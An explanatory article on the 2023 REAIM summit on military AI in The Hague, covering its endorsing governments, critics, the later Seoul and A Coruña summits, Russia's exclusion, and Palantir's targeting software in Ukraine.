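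### How many governments endorsed the Call?

Fifty-seven countries endorsed the call to action, although the Dutch government has given three different figures. Hoekstra told the closing session that "more than 60 countries" had already endorsed it, and Reuters reported the same number (Sterling, 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*). In June, the ministers told parliament that the number was more than 50.

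*REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the Dutch government's official list, has 57 entries. The American Society of International Law's note dates the list to 21 February, five days after the summit. "More than 50" is a vaguer way of giving the same figure, and the ministers' letter linked to the list. "More than 60" was too high. Perhaps some delegations indicated their support on the day and their governments did not then confirm it, but nobody has explained the difference. The word "territories" may be in the title to accommodate Palestine, one of the 57.

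The list of supporters published by the Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes the United States, China, Britain and France, four of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The fifth, Russia, had not been invited. The supporters are regionally diverse, as the ministers said, but 31 of the 57 are European, not counting Turkey or the Caucasus. Only four are African (Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia and Zimbabwe) and three Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and El Salvador).

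Several important governments attended the summit but did not endorse the Call. Sterling names Israel, and Just Security adds India, Brazil and South Africa. The list of endorsers also omits the Philippines, despite Sorreta's speech, and Austria, one of the main advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

These governments did not share a position that would explain their decisions. Brazil, South Africa, Austria and the Philippines wanted stronger rules than the Call offered, while India had consistently resisted negotiating a treaty. Chile had co-sponsored proposals for a treaty at the UN and still endorsed the Call, so wanting a treaty did not prevent a government from signing. The ministers said only that some countries had not yet been able to join "on the basis of various considerations", and that the Netherlands would keep involving them.

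### The commission and the next host

The Global Commission was little more than a plan when Hoekstra announced it, and in his closing speech he asked the audience to think about its structure. According to the Government of the Netherlands, the commission was to clarify how to define AI in the military domain, work out how to develop and use it responsibly, and set out conditions for governing it effectively. The ministers said in June that its members would come from politics, business, universities and civil society, supported by a group of academics. They also said they were still settling the commission's membership and mandate with South Korea.

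The commission first met in person in Washington in July 2024, seventeen months after the announcement. It then met in Seoul, Stellenbosch and Abu Dhabi, and held its fifth and last meeting in The Hague in June 2025, according to HCSS's *Fifth GC REAIM Meeting The Hague during the 2025 NATO Summit* (2025). HCSS, a think tank, provided the secretariat. The commission produced a Strategic Guidance Report on responsible AI in the military domain, which gave the advice the ministers had promised, but governments have no obligation to follow it.

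Park announced that South Korea would host the second summit in cooperation with the Netherlands, and mentioned the country's experience of hosting international conferences on cyberspace and nuclear security. Dutch officials expected the summit to take place in late 2024 or early 2025. The Dutch government agreed to pay for regional workshops in the meantime, run by the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, to train officials who would then train others.

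### "Where is the enforcement mechanism?"

That question came from Jessica Dorsey, who had spoken on the algorithmic warfare panel. She told Sterling that the Call was too weak, because it let states develop military AI however they liked as long as they could describe the result as responsible. She called the American declaration a "missed opportunity" for leadership.

Human Rights Watch focused on the American text, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over AI weapons. It challenged the United States to define "appropriate" and to start negotiating binding law. A month later, in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Human Rights Watch researchers Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham criticised both documents for accepting the continued development of autonomous weapons, and said they might even encourage more investment in such weapons.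 They contrasted the documents with a communiqué calling for urgent treaty negotiations, which more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states had adopted in Costa Rica a week after the summit.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also objected to the procedure in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023). The Dutch and the Americans released their texts at the same time, during the closing ceremony, so people attending the summit could not discuss either in any depth. This criticism is in tension with the ministers' account of a Call that reflected talks with civil society, though both can be accurate, because governments could have asked people for their views beforehand without showing them a draft. The Declaration contained no prohibitions, although, as the campaign pointed out, the United States had already accepted in a joint proposal at the UN that states must prohibit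 some autonomous weapons.

The Dutch government answered the demand for binding rules with the argument Hoekstra had already made about a weapons ban, that binding agreements make sense only if enough countries support them. *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), an April memo by officials at the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, extended this argument to other military AI. The ministers' letter to parliament argued that a broad global dialogue was essential for effective regulation later, and that this dialogue had begun now that both the United States and China were on board.

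This is a reasonable defence of not seeking a treaty in February 2023, when the United States opposed one, but a much less convincing defence of the Call itself. A voluntary text can be specific, as the Americans showed the same day with guidelines on legal reviews and senior oversight. The Dutch could have asked for something similar, and the most likely reason they did not is that fewer governments would have signed. The officials never said how many countries would be "enough", or which ones, so it is hard to tell when their condition would be met.

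### Seoul and A Coruña

The two later summits give some idea of what happened to that broad support when the texts became more specific.

| Summit | Governments attending | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | About 85 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

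In Seoul, governments adopted a "Blueprint for Action", which covered risk assessments and appropriate human involvement in the use of force. The attendance figure in the table is the number of states at the ministerial round table. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) gives a figure of 96 countries, but that covers all participants, who included 38 officials of ministerial rank. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports that about 30 governments that sent representatives, including China's, did not back the document.

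The A Coruña document had 20 principles, including clear chains of command and the sharing of information about national oversight. Only 35 countries signed on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). China sent a deputy director-general from its foreign ministry but did not sign. The list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, shows that ten more countries joined later, but not the United States or China. It includes Austria and the Philippines, which had stayed out in 2023, but still not Israel, India, Brazil or South Africa.

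The Reuters report also states, incorrectly, that China endorsed neither of the earlier documents. China did not endorse the Seoul document, but it is on the official list of endorsers for the one from The Hague.

Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the A Coruña process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. That suggests the Call's vagueness helped attract signatures in 2023. But delegates also blamed tension between the United States and its European allies, and the wording alone probably doesn't explain why the United States didn't sign in A Coruña, since it had written a more detailed text itself in 2023.

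## How did the war in Ukraine and Russia's exclusion affect the summit?

The organisers did not invite Russia, because it had invaded Ukraine almost a year earlier. Ukraine did not attend either. Speakers still cited the war as evidence of what military AI could do. The most prominent account of the war came from the head of an American company whose software Ukraine was using.

### Two absences

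Six days before the summit, AFP reported that Russia had not been invited because of its invasion of Ukraine. Sterling and van den Berg (2023), in *Ukraine war shows urgency of military AI, Palantir CEO says*, attribute the decision to both hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea. China was invited, and Dutch officials cited its importance in technology and AI as the reason.

Ukraine's absence is harder to explain. Sterling mentions it without giving a reason or saying whether the hosts had invited Ukraine. Ukraine's government may have had more urgent business, but this is a guess. It probably had no lasting objection to the summits, since it endorsed the outcome document of the third summit in 2026.

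The Dutch government's official list of endorsements of the Call to Action has 57 names, and neither Russia nor Ukraine is among them. Some encyclopedia entries wrongly say that Russia endorsed it. The error may come from misremembered news reports, which usually named the United States and China as the most important supporters.

There seems to be no English-language record of a Russian response in February 2023. Russia did criticise the summits in papers it sent to the UN in 2025 and 2026.

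### Palantir's part in the war

On 1 February 2023, two weeks before the summit, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said the company was "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". A spokesperson gave tanks and artillery as examples of the targets (Dastin, 2023).

Palantir's decision-support software uses data from satellites, social media and other sources to show where an army's forces are. Suppose a satellite image shows three vehicles on a road beside a wood, and an hour later somebody posts a photograph of a tank on the same road. Two analysts who each saw only one of these images might ignore it. If the software puts both on one map, with times and places, an officer can see that the vehicles are a possible target, search the rest of the data for confirmation, and look for a gun within range.

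Mykhailo Fedorov, then a Ukrainian vice prime minister, described the last step at a Palantir event in Davos that January. He said Ukraine compiled information on enemy movements in a system such as Palantir's, and the military chose a course of action based on it. People therefore made the decision, but Klonowska's warning in the Asser session applies because the software had already shaped what they knew.

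At the summit, Karp said the war had turned military AI from a "highly erudite ethics discussion" into a top concern for armies. He argued that a country spending $65 billion a year on its forces, as he said Russia did, would still be at "a massive disadvantage" against an opponent with digital targeting and AI. Capelouto reports that he also said governments should look at how much of their defence budgets went to AI. AI Business' *Palantir CEO* has the fullest account of the speech.

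Palantir would gain if they took this advice. That same week it announced the first profitable quarter in its 20-year history. Government customers provided $1.07 billion of its $1.91 billion in 2022 revenue. The press reports of Karp's claim about targeting contain no figures to check it against, and he has since made a more modest claim. In *Palantir’s AI Vision Meets Its Strongest Test in Ukraine* (2026), an interview with the sympathetic Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, he said that Palantir had supplied parts of the targeting system and that Ukrainians had built much of it themselves.

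Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American research organisation, spoke on another panel. He told IO+, in *AI is reshaping warfare*, that Russian military academics had written relevant and interesting analyses of AI before the invasion, but that there was "a huge gap" between these and the war their army fought. He blamed Russia's difficulties on military, industrial and political problems, which better software would not necessarily have solved. He also expected Russia to copy quickly whatever worked for Ukraine.

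Russia was already testing some AI equipment. On 2 February, Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency, announced that four Markers had arrived in the Donbas. These are tank-like robots that use AI to process what their cameras see. Bendett thought they would have little effect in the short term because Russian industry was not preparing to produce hundreds of them.

Sterling reported that Ukraine was using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting, but gave no details of either. The best-known analyst of the war on the programme was Lawrence Freedman, a historian of strategy. Security Delta's *Military AI in Focus During REAIM Summit in the Hague* announced him, under a misspelt name, as a top speaker who had exposed the Russian army's flaws soon after the invasion. The main press reports do not quote him and he does not appear in the official video, so it is unclear whether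 he spoke.

### A rule that Karp supported

Karp wanted companies to be able to explain and verify how armies had used their technology. His example was an attack, ordered with the help of AI, on troops near a hospital or school. He thought investigators should be able to find out afterwards which data sources and feeds went into the decision and analyse how it was made. Karp said both the law and government purchasing rules should require this, and he thought the purchasing rules were more important.

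This was more specific than any request to companies in the Call to Action. An army could enforce the rule without a treaty by refusing to buy software that lacked such records. The rule would probably also help Palantir against competitors, since the company had spent years building data systems for armed forces. The records would only partly answer Dorsey's question about how anyone could review an opaque system's decisions. They would show that the software had used a satellite image from that morning, but not necessarily why it had mistaken a school bus for a troop carrier.

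### Had armies already "unleashed" AI?

On the day of Karp's speech, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the opening of the REAIM Summit*, told the audience that "unlike nuclear weapons, AI has not been unleashed on the battlefield". He thought this gave governments time to act first, whereas they had agreed to ban expanding bullets and chemical weapons only after these had caused terrible injuries. But he added that the war in Ukraine already showed the influence of new technology, "including drones and cyberattacks".

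Drones and cyberattacks do not have to involve AI, so those two statements are compatible. The speech is harder to reconcile with what Hoekstra had told journalists on 9 February, when AFP quoted him as saying, "You already see that AI is being used in the war". The Dutch government also published a Call to Action that describes armed forces as increasing their use of AI "across a range of applications and contexts".

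Hoekstra was most likely using "AI" in two senses. When he compared it with nuclear weapons, he seems to have meant machines that choose whom to kill, or AI used on a scale that changes war completely. Karp was talking about software that finds tanks for people to shoot at. If so, the two men did not disagree about the facts. Sweijs made both points in the session on algorithmic warfare. HCSS quotes him as saying that AI was affecting war in many ways, but not yet through battalions of "Terminators". In *The Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, Sweijs (2023) wrote that AI was already making armed forces more effective by improving their picture of the battlefield and helping them decide faster.

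By the summit's own broad definition of military AI, though, Hoekstra's sentence was wrong, and this affects his argument. In the closing speech, he said that "for the first time in history we are ahead of the future", then added, "But only just." He compared the summit to closing the stable door before the horse bolts. Rules could still come before the widespread use of autonomous weapons, but it was too late for them to come before targeting software, which took up much of the programme and which Ukraine was using in a major war.

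Hoekstra's case for acting early was therefore strongest for autonomous weapons, but the ministers had chosen not to seek decisions on these outside the UN. For decision-support software, the risk management he recommended was a more realistic aim than prevention. Even that would be difficult during a war, as Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, argued on the main stage. Civilians constantly try to minimise risk, he said in a clip included in the Dutch government's video, but in war "you have to take risks".

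### AI in the war by 2026

Ukraine's use of AI has since grown in the way Karp described. Fedorov, now the defence minister, listed Palantir's current work when Karp visited Kyiv in May 2026. According to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026), that work includes detailed analysis of air attacks, AI that processes large volumes of intelligence, and help with planning strikes deep inside Russia.

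In January 2026 Ukraine also opened the Brave1 Dataroom, set up with Palantir and defence institutions, where Ukrainian companies can train and test AI models on combat data. One purpose is to detect and intercept Shaheds, the attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. UNITED24 Media reports that officials aim to identify every aerial target and intercept at least 95% of them. Soldiers report what works at the front, and engineers can have a new version in use within weeks. A summit held every year or two will struggle to keep up with changes this fast.

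Karp told the outlet that people must be able "up to the last moment to pull the plug". That is a lower standard than General Vollmer set in The Hague, where he said that a human always has to make the decision. Someone who can stop an attack has not necessarily chosen it. The difference may be acceptable for shooting down drones, as the Dutch navy already thinks it is for the Goalkeeper, but it matters a great deal for strikes on people.

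Neither of these 2026 reports establishes how often weapons in Ukraine select targets by themselves, so they cannot show whether the time Hoekstra thought governments had to deal with autonomous weapons has run out. For targeting software, Karp's expectations have been more accurate than Hoekstra's.

### Should the hosts have invited Russia?

In the opening speech, Hoekstra accused Russia of violating humanitarian law "in the most gruesome way". He did not mention inviting Russia, but his accusation suggests why an invitation would have been awkward. The Call commits its supporters to using military AI in line with international law, and Russia's endorsement would have been hard to take seriously while its army was attacking Ukraine. If, as Dorsey complained, the Call let governments do as they liked provided they called it responsible, Russia could also have used its signature as a defence.

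Such assurances are easy to give and prove little. Russia, for example, stated in its 2025 submission to the UN that its armed forces "adhere strictly" to humanitarian law.

The counterargument is that a norm may be worth little if a major military power has no part in it. Hoekstra had himself argued along these lines against seeking a weapons ban without the major powers. Karp warned the summit that Russia and China completely understood the importance of AI in war. Before the third summit, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* predicted that Russia's absence and limited American involvement would lead some people to question how much that summit could achieve.

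Russia makes the same case in harsher terms. In its 2025 submission, it called the summits "non-inclusive" and "destructive" and objected to talks without major developers of AI weapons, among which it counted itself. In a June 2026 working paper, the Russian Federation (2026) described them as an attempt by a narrow circle to write standards and impose them on everybody else. It also asked who decides, and by what criteria, whether a country's use of AI is "responsible". That is a fair question about the Call, which contains no such criteria. But 80 governments, including China's, are not a narrow circle, and any of them could decline to endorse the text.

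An invitation would probably not have won Russia's support. In its 2026 paper, Russia rejects "responsible" use as a basis for global talks and considers it inappropriate even to discuss reliability and explainability, both of which were central to the first theme in The Hague. It also calls restrictions premature until states agree on terminology. Its exclusion from the summit three years earlier may have hardened this position, but the position is consistent with Russia's resistance to a treaty in Geneva. China's example is another reason to doubt that an invitation would have been enough, since China took part in the Seoul summit but refused to support its document. According to Just Security, China objected mainly to wording about human involvement in decisions on nuclear weapons.

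Russia's attendance might still have been useful even if it had not signed the Call. REAIM did not work by consensus, so Russia could not have vetoed the Call as it can veto decisions in Geneva. The Call's firmest commitment was to keep talking, which is more valuable with an adversary than with an ally, especially about nuclear command, where one side's software could misread what the other side is doing. The hosts would have had to weigh that benefit against giving Russia a platform a few days before the first anniversary of the invasion, and some governments might have stayed away in protest. Excluding Russia was defensible for a two-day meeting in February 2023 but is harder to defend as a permanent arrangement.

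The texts themselves were not closed to Russia. Hoekstra wanted as many other countries as possible to join the Call, and Jenkins told reporters that the United States was open to working with "any country that is interested in joining us". Since 2024 the summit's hosts have also taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where Russia has a seat. According to Just Security, the Assembly's growing role is a response to criticism that processes outside it do not involve all states.

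In its 2026 paper, written for consultations there, Russia accepts a dialogue on military AI in principle, but opposes a new UN working group on the subject and wants any exchange of information to be voluntary. Its list of possible topics still includes measures to build confidence between states and "AI systems that directly support combat operations". The second topic would cover much of the software the Dutch had wanted governments to discuss in The Hague.
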